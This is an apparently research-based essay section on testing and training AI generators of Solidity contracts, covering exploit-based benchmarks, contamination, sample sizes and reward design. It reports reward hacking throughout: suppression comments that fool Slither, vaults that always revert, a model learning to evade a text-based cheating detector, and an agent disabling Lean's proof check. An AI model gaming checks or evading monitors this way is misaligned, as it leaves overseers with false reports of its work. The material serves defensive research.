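The harness must specify which functions of the new contract take deposits and which make payments, and it must include an attacker that can call back. The fuzzer then searches for a sequence of calls that breaks the property. The original attack and the version with the accomplice both have *D* = 1 and *W* = 2. The sums must cover all the attacker's accounts, because otherwise an ordinary use of `give` would look like theft by the person who received the entry. For the same reason, honest users in the harness must not give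 their entries to the attacker.

This property also catches some attacks that leave a contract solvent. In the earlier liquidation at a false price, the lending contract lost nothing it owned, but Alice, as the attacker, gained $300,000. The harness detects this gain only if it values all her tokens at the market price, including those she started with.

Wang, Yu and colleagues define profit this broadly, as the rise in the value of an attacker's holdings after fees. They note that the definition also covers ordinary arbitrage and liquidations. If the market price of WETH really fell to 1,200 USDC, Bob's limit would be 96,000 USDC, and anyone could repay his 100,000 USDC debt and receive WETH worth 120,000 USDC. The contract is meant to allow that 20,000 USDC profit. The harness must therefore either keep the market price at 4,000 USDC, where no liquidation should be possible, or subtract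 the profits the contract is meant to offer.

A profit test also misses attacks that only cause damage. Wang, Yu and colleagues add a second kind of test for these, such as checking whether an asset has become permanently unusable. In the vault, this would detect an attack that leaves Alice unable to withdraw.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence by itself. In March 2026, Peng, Wu and Zhou reported that five AI agents, given up to six hours per incident, failed to make a profit from any of 22 incidents in which real attackers had already stolen from the contracts. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that a newer model, given eight attempts at each contract, stole from all 12 in another recent set. The newer model might well exploit a contract that the five agents could not.

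Each property therefore needs a control. Before testing any generated vault, the tester should run the same search, with the same time limit, on the vault that was robbed. If the search doesn't find the theft, a pass for the new vault means little. The fork helps because it supplies the same money, exchange pools and loans that the attacker had.

Having a model rewrite a contract behind a fixed interface gives the clearer result, but it tests only whether the model can complete or repair existing code. Checking the property works on contracts that the model writes from scratch, but the search for violations may miss some. A model that improves on the rewriting test but not on the property check may have learned to repair familiar code without learning to design safer contracts.

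### When the model already knows the attack

Past exploits are public, often with an explanation of the bug and its fix. A generator that saw one in training could avoid the bug in that contract without writing safer code elsewhere. It could also reproduce the original function from memory, including the bug. In either case, the result would be a poor guide to how the generator handles new contracts.

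About 36 of EVMbench's 40 code collections date from before August 2025, according to Peng, Wu and Zhou, so many models may have seen them during training. EVMbench includes a marker that lets developers exclude its files from future training data, but OpenZeppelin notes that this does not exclude audit reports that were already public.

Changing the code's appearance may help a little. Xiao, Li and colleagues had language models convert a set of old teaching contracts to Solidity 0.8.26, partly so that the code would differ from what the models had seen. The conversion can also remove the bug, for example in an old contract that subtracts after paying, so the tester has to run the attack on the converted contract first.

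A split by date is stronger. It uses only attacks that happened after the generator's training data ends. Model developers don't always publish that cutoff date, so Peng, Wu and Zhou used the release date of the newest model, which must come later. If someone trains the generator further, the cutoff has to move to the end of that training.

Even a recent attack may exploit an old bug. DeFiHackLabs labels both the MetaLend theft of November 2023 and the Channels Finance theft of December 2023 as inflation attacks on Compound v2-style code. A model whose training data ended between the two could have learned about the second attack from the first. Attacks that share a flaw or copied code should therefore stay on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. The vulnerable contract may also be much older than the theft, so the model could have seen its code, though not an explanation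 of the flaw.

Contracts that were never public avoid this problem but have had less scrutiny. EVMbench added audits of Tempo, a new payment blockchain, to its contest cases, and all four findings that OpenZeppelin disputed came from those audits.

### How much a small set can show

A date split leaves few cases. SCONE-bench has 405 in total, but about 34 from after 1 March 2025, and the updated version that Cheng and colleagues used has 12 from 2026. If a generator's contracts stop a share *p* of *n* attacks, a simple 95% confidence interval for its true rate is

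p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table applies this to a generator that stops half the attacks in each set.

| Set of attacks | Cases | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCONE-bench, from 2026 | 12 | 22% to 78% |
| Peng, Wu and Zhou's incidents | 22 | 29% to 71% |
| SCONE-bench, after 1 March 2025 | 34 | 33% to 67% |
| All of SCONE-bench | 405 | 45% to 55% |

The formula fails at the extremes. If the generator stops all 12 attacks, the interval has zero width, which would mean that its true rate is certainly 100%. But a generator with a true rate of 78% would still stop all 12 about one time in twenty.

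One useful way to compare a model before and after training is to look only at the attacks whose result changed. Suppose the model stopped 11 of 22 attacks before training and 15 afterwards, stopping six it had previously missed and missing two it had previously stopped. If training had made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least six improvements out of eight would be 37/256, or 14%. The rise from 50% to 68% could therefore easily be luck. Having the model write each contract ten times, as in *SolBehave*, reduces the effect of chance on its answers but doesn't add new attacks.

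New cases arrive slowly. DeFiHackLabs gained 120 incidents in the 14 months that Wang, Yu and colleagues studied, or fewer than nine a month, and six of those were not attacks that any outsider could have carried out. Collecting 100 usable cases after a model's release would take about a year. Automation shortens the wait for each reproduction, and in a two-month live trial their system took a median of 59 minutes to produce a working test.

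### Why the set works only once

Suppose a developer adds the 22 attacks to the training reward and the model learns to stop all of them. The developer knows that training worked on those attacks but can't tell how well the model would stop new ones. The interval above no longer applies, because it assumes a sample of cases the model wasn't trained on.

The set can lose its value as a held-out check even if it is never used in the reward. A developer might train seven versions of a generator with different weights, each with an even chance of stopping any given attack. If the developer tests all seven on the 22 attacks and keeps the best, that version will stop about 14 on average, or 64%, although it is no better than the others. Adjusting the prompts after reading the failed cases can inflate the score in a similar way.

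A developer can use the older attacks for training and for such choices, and keep the newest ones for a single test of the finished model. The developer would report the result whatever it is and then move those attacks into the training set, so testing the next model would require newer attacks.

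## How should the tools' results be combined into one reward?

The reward has to combine the results of a compiler, Slither, a fuzzer and perhaps a prover into one number for each contract. The formula can let a good result from one tool offset a bad result from another, or it can give no credit unless the contract passes every check. Neither kind of formula can correct a tool that wrongly reports a pass. A held-out set of past exploits can show whether the reward worked, but only after training.

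### Five vaults under three rewards

Suppose a GRPO group contains five vaults:

- a correct one
- one with the plain reentrancy bug
- one with the same bug and a comment that switches off Slither's warning
- one whose withdrawals always revert
- one with the bug in a form that Slither misses, and with so many branches that a symbolic search runs out of time

The compiler, Slither and a symbolic search check the five contracts. The compiler accepts all five. Only Slither's High-severity findings count. The symbolic search looks in the bytecode for any attack, including attacks with callbacks, that leaves the vault insolvent. The script that runs the tools records a pass whenever a tool reports no problem, even if the tool ran out of time.

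The first reward is a weighted sum, like the one Yu and colleagues used for SmartCoder-R1:

R = 0.2 × compiles + 0.4 × Slither clean + 0.4 × search clean

The second treats the three checks as gates, so a vault scores 1 if it passes all of them and 0 if it fails any. The third adds another gate, a test that ordinary users can deposit ether and get it back. It also records an unfinished search as inconclusive and leaves that vault out of the group. The scores are illustrative and based on how the tools work, not on an actual run.

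| Vault | Weighted sum | Advantage | Gates | Advantage | Gates, payment test and inconclusive result | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1.0 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.82 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Reentrant | 0.2 | −1.75 | 0 | −1.22 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Reentrant, warning suppressed | 0.6 | −0.50 | 0 | −1.22 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Always reverts | 1.0 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.82 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Reentrant, too many branches | 1.0 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.82 | Inconclusive | None |

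Three vaults tie for the highest score under both the weighted sum and the plain gates: the correct one, the useless one and the one too complicated to check. Only the third reward scores the correct vault above all the others.

The plain gates improve on the weighted sum in one respect. Under the weighted sum, the suppression comment adds 0.4 points even though the search still finds the bug. In a group of five reentrant vaults, only one of which has the comment, that vault would get an advantage of +2, and training would teach the model to write the comment. Under the gates, all five would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

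Adding the payment test to the weighted sum wouldn't be enough. With weights of 0.2 for compiling, 0.3 for each of the two security checks and 0.2 for the payment test, the vault that always reverts scores 0.8. The group's average is 0.78, so this vault still gets a slightly positive advantage (+0.09).

Partial credit for an inconclusive result is risky too. If the vault with too many branches scored 0.2 under the third reward, its advantage would be −0.10 in this group, but in a group without the correct vault, the other three would score 0 and its advantage would be +1.73, as large as the correct vault's in the table. Many groups would look like this early in training, when correct vaults are rare. Leaving the vault out avoids the problem.

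### When a weight is too small

A large enough penalty can act as a gate. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HACKTRACE* on ordinary programming problems. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using prompts that allowed it to cheat, for example by printing the expected outputs of the visible tests. A solution earned 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight λ times a cheating score between 0 and 1. The score came from a detector that reads the model's internal states as the model generates the solution.

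| Weight λ | Share of passing solutions that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| No penalty | 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% |
| 10 | 2.7% |

With a penalty weight of 0.5, a cheating solution still earns 0.5 when the detector is certain it cheated, while an honest failure earns 0, so training favours cheating even if the detector is always right. With a weight of 10, the same cheating solution earns −9. The cheating rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because only 0.9% of solutions took a shortcut when the prompt didn't allow it.

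Weights can also fail because one goal is easier than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often the answers were too long. They then made the length reward conditional on the answer being correct. With plain GRPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, from 50.2% to 53.3%, but accuracy fell by about one percentage point on three other sets and stayed the same on a fourth.

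The conditional reward worked better with GDPO, the method the paper is named after. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards up, whereas GRPO adds them first. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. A contract reward has the same imbalance, because silencing a warning is much easier than getting the accounting right. GDPO wouldn't fix the weighted sum in the table of vaults, though, because the correct vault, the one that always reverts and the one with too many branches get the same result on every check. No method of normalising can separate them.

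### The price of a strict gate

A false alarm does more harm when a check is a gate. The vault with the checked subtraction would score 0 because of Slither's warning, although nobody can drain it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a related problem in Python, where models received an analyser's warnings while writing code. When a warning contradicted the task, the models tended to follow the warning and break the program. The paper recommends filtering out such warnings first.

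If Slither reports possible reentrancy in the vault, the script could run the fuzzer with the attacker contract and fail the vault only if an attack succeeds.

Strict gates also mean that groups in which nothing passes again give no training signal. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) counters this with partial credit for tests, and it penalizes static findings. For contracts, it is safest to give partial credit only after the security gates have been passed. A vault that passes them could receive a reward equal to the lowest acceptance rate among its functions, while a vault that an attacker can drain would receive nothing, even if it worked well for honest users.

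*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) multiplies scores instead of using a gate. Its method, SecCoderX, trains models to write secure code in five languages, none of them Solidity. A separate model judges whether the code is secure, and secure code earns 2 points. Empty programs would always count as safe, so to discourage them the reward compares each program's length and structure with what the code-writing model produced before training. It multiplies the security points by this comparison and adds the result to the separate scores.

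An empty program in the right format gets −3 points, an insecure program of normal length gets 2, and a secure one of normal length gets between 6 and 8. A vault that always reverts would also get between 6 and 8, because the reward checks length and structure instead of testing whether the vault pays out. The vault has 14 lines where the original has 17, and the reward tolerates programs up to 30% shorter.

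The results still show that rewarding security alone can make generated code less likely to work. Wu and colleagues scored methods by counting a secure program only to the extent that it works. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SecCoderX raised this score from 32.5% to 35.8%, while two earlier methods lowered it to about 20%. On one benchmark, one of the earlier methods raised the share of secure programs from 62% to 69% but cut the score for working code from 54% to 26%.

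The only evidence for gates in Solidity comes from revision, not training. When Goel and colleagues removed the audit gate from their revision loop, the share of contracts that compiled fell by 5.2 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the results rose from 4.89 to 10.31.

### Measuring errors before training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) proposes a way to test a reward before using it. The test takes pairs of outputs that differ in true quality and measures how often the worse one gets the higher score, counting a tie as half. The paper calls this share the selection error. It is 0 for a reward that ranks every pair correctly and 0.5 for one that ranks them at random.

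Only one of the five vaults is good, so four pairs differ in quality. The weighted sum ranks the correct vault above two of the others and ties it with the remaining two:

(0 + 0 + ½ + ½) / 4 = 0.25

The plain gates also have a selection error of 0.25. The third reward has a selection error of 0 on the three pairs it scores.

A reward is optimistic if it overstates quality on average and pessimistic if it understates it. With a true quality of 1 for the correct vault and 0 for the others, the weighted sum is 0.56 too high on average and the plain gates are 0.40 too high. Missed bugs make a reward too high and false alarms make it too low, so the two can cancel out in the average and are worth counting separately.

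To find out how such errors affect training, Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task where they could compute the true quality of every output. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain the decisions of access policies, which are rules that decide whether an AI agent may take a certain action. Each case had ten features, such as the agent's role and the tool it wanted to use, and the model had to name the ones that determined the decision. There were only 124,416 possible cases, so a program could check every explanation exactly. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps on the exact reward and on several flawed ones.

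One flawed reward checked only whether the features named in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. Naming extra features never lowered the score, so the model learned to pad its explanations, and late in training one named eight features when only three mattered. On held-out cases, the flawed reward was 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With the exact reward, quality rose to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. A solvency score for a vault has the same flaw, because adding unnecessary restrictions never lowers it.

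Another reward checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Almost every explanation did so from the start, so all candidates in a group usually got the same score, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. Strict gates cause the same problem when every candidate fails. A reward for compiling would cause it once the model's contracts nearly always compiled.

Some flawed rewards did little damage. One used an outdated policy with a rule missing and scored explanations much too low, but it still ranked them in nearly the right order. Quality rose to 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs with this reward. Random errors were harmless when they affected 5% of the features, but at 15% the model ended up worse than it started.

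Optimistic rewards did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones with the same selection error, after adjusting for steps without a signal. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The padded explanations did less than half as much damage as before, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The direction of the effect is therefore much better supported than its size.

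They recommend erring on the side of pessimism. Applying this to Solidity is an inference from a different task and a small model. A strict security check is also safe only if the reward includes a reliable test that the contract works, because a false alarm on a correct contract raises the relative reward of the others. Suppose Slither wrongly flags the correct vault. Under the plain gates, the correct vault scores 0, while the vault that always reverts and the one with too many branches still score 1. The correct vault's advantage falls to −0.82, the other two get +1.22, and the selection error rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

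A developer could measure the selection error of a Solidity reward with a few dozen contracts whose faults are known. The set should include over-restricted contracts and sound contracts that tools often flag, because contracts with only ordinary bugs would miss the errors that training is most likely to exploit.

### When another tool helps

Suppose Slither misses 10% of buggy contracts and a fuzzer misses 20%, and the reward rejects any contract that either tool flags. If their misses are independent, together they miss 2%. If the fuzzer misses every buggy contract that Slither misses, together they still miss 10%, so adding the fuzzer catches no more buggy contracts. Combining the tools can also increase false alarms. If they wrongly flag 5% and 10% of sound contracts, together they will wrongly flag up to 15%.

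Using more tools caught more bugs in some published comparisons but not in others. Nine tools together found many more bugs in Durieux and Abreu's short contracts than the best single tool did. In the real attacks that Chaliasos and colleagues studied, four additional tools found nothing that Slither had missed.

Tools that examine different evidence are more likely to make different errors. The suppression comment hides the bug from Slither but not from the symbolic search, because it doesn't change the code that runs. Jiang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they combined detectors. A detector based on code structure caught nearly all cheating when the model could edit the tests, but did no better than chance when the model couldn't. A combined detector that also used features of the expected outputs and readings of the model's internal states caught 99% of cheating overall and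 falsely flagged 1% of honest solutions.

Tools that check the same specification all miss the bugs it doesn't cover. A fuzzer, a symbolic executor and SMTChecker can all check the solvency invariant, but all three would pass the vault that takes deposits without recording them, so their agreement doesn't show that the contract is correct. Adding a test that compares payments with the harness's own records would help more than adding a fourth tool that checks the same invariant.

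The tools' errors may also stop being independent during training. If 2% of buggy contracts get past both tools, those contracts earn full reward and the other 98% earn nothing. Training will make the contracts that get past both tools more common, so a bug that survives training is probably one every tool misses.

### How hard selection and training push

Selection error affects both best-of-n selection and the direction of GRPO's updates, as Arunkumar and colleagues note, but the two don't exploit it equally. Suppose that 1% of a model's vaults contain a trick that scores higher than any correct vault. If the user draws *n* candidates and keeps the best one, the chance of getting the trick is

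1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 8 candidates this is 8%, and with 64 it is 47%.

A small preference for the trick compounds during training. If each step raises the odds of the trick relative to a correct vault by 5%, the odds grow by a factor of about 1,500 over 150 steps, so a trick that starts at 1% ends at 94%. Real updates vary in size and may stop when every candidate uses the trick, but the example shows why an error rate that is tolerable for choosing among eight contracts may ruin a training run. Errors are also easier to undo after selection, because the model hasn't changed and the developer can fix the check and score the same candidates again.

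A compromise is to select the best outputs once and fine-tune the model on them. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the Qwen Team did this for web pages. They generated four candidates per prompt, had a program click through each page and a model judge the result, and kept those that did best. Fine-tuning on these raised the score on a human-rated benchmark from 78 to 84. Because the model adjusts to the judge only once, it has less opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes than in a long GRPO run.

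Selection can also use slower tools. An hour of symbolic search on each of eight candidates takes eight hours of computing, which is reasonable for a contract that will hold millions of dollars. The same search on each of the 48,000 candidates in the earlier GRPO example would take more than five years on a single processor.

### Running the cheap tools first

Gates let the script stop at the first failure, whereas a weighted sum needs a result from every tool. The next table shows how much time this could save. Slither's time comes from Abdelaziz and colleagues, and the other figures are assumptions.

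| Check | Time per contract | Share that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler | 0.5 seconds | 80% |
| Slither | 1.3 seconds | 50% |
| Payment test and fuzzing | 20 seconds | 40% |
| Symbolic search | 300 seconds | Last check |

Only 80% of contracts reach Slither, 40% reach the fuzzer and 16% reach the symbolic search, so the average time per contract is

0.5 + 0.8 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.16 × 300 = 57.5 seconds

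Stopping at the first tool that rejects a contract takes about 770 processor-hours for 48,000 candidates, compared with 4,290 if every tool runs on every contract. Dividing each tool's time by the share of contracts it rejects, then running the tools from the lowest result to the highest, gives the best order. A slow tool can therefore come early if it rejects nearly every contract.

The time saved shrinks as the model improves, because more contracts reach the slow symbolic search. If 95% of contracts pass each of the first three checks, 86% reach the search, and the total rises to about 3,700 hours. A developer who budgets time based on the first day of training will therefore budget too little. The developer could run the search on only a random sample of contracts, but would then need a rule for scoring the rest without it.

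Wu and colleagues rejected static analysis for training partly because they considered tools such as CodeQL too slow to score thousands of programs per step. They also say that many such tools can't handle code that doesn't compile. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find vulnerabilities instead. On average it found 81% of them, but only 59% of its alarms were correct. Slither takes about a second, so the speed argument applies more to Mythril and the provers.

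### Detectors that stop working

A model can also learn to exploit the errors of a reward-hacking detector. In a GRPO run, Jiang and colleagues used a detector based only on the words in a solution as the penalty, with a weight of 10. At first, the detector gave a cheating solution a higher cheating score than an honest one 96% of the time. By step 240, it did so only 14% of the time. The model's cheating solutions by then contained hardly any comments, and 339 of 344 got past the detector. Cheating was back to 46% of the passing solutions in training.

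The detector that reads internal states wasn't used in this run's penalty, and it still flagged 96% of the cheating. A penalty based on the structure of the code also worked for longer. In a separate run with that penalty, cheating was at 1.2% and the model hadn't evaded the penalty by step 240. These results suggest that a model could also learn to evade rewards like SmartCoder-R1's, which search the text of the code and the reasoning for patterns. They also support keeping one detector out of the reward, for the same reason that a developer keeps back a set of past exploits.

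In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used a monitor that penalised the model for actions matching a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the published fix. After each stage of training, a reviewing model examined recent attempts, mainly those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and added new tricks to the list. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while the rate of legitimate solutions collapsed.

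The team reported that successful hacks almost disappeared, but it used the same monitor to identify them, so this result needs some caution. Any trick the monitor missed would have counted as an honest solution. The overall pass rate, including hacks, fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the monitor made the model worse.

The same team found that when judges only read the code and looked at screenshots, models could raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The judge that used the page in a browser didn't have this problem. This is a reason to weight tests that run a contract more heavily than tools that only read its code.

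### Separate grading environments

A generator that can run commands might change the tests or the tools. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company guarded against this when it trained its coding model, Beam. The model worked in one environment, and the tests ran in a second environment that received only its finished changes. Reflection deleted the project history that could reveal the answer. Another model examined the solutions that passed, and any it judged to be a hack earned zero. The description doesn't compare hacking rates with and without these measures, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

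Running a check in a separate environment doesn't help if the submission can change the check. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean. The agent submitted an invalid proof, along with changes that turned off Lean's final proof check. The separate environment applied the changes and awarded full marks. In a Solidity project, a Slither suppression comment or a Foundry settings file could do something similar, unless the grader strips comments and supplies its own settings.

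Zheng and colleagues compared six ways of isolating an agent from its grader. A separate grading environment removed most weaknesses in four of their seven categories, but none of the six methods fixed graders that treat an error as a pass, or tests that miss the purpose of the task. A grader has the first problem if it accepts Mythril's exit status of zero after a failed run, and requiring positive evidence that the analysis ran fixes this. A solvency test that passes a vault with no working withdrawals has the second problem, which requires better tests.

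A model that reviews passing solutions, like Reflection's, can catch some of what remains. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested such reviewers on 517 coding sessions, about half of which contained a hack. On a measure that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms, the best model of January 2026, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it was given one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Newer models may do better. GRPO already generates a group of contracts for every prompt, so the reviewer could easily compare them, though this would help less if they all used the same trick.
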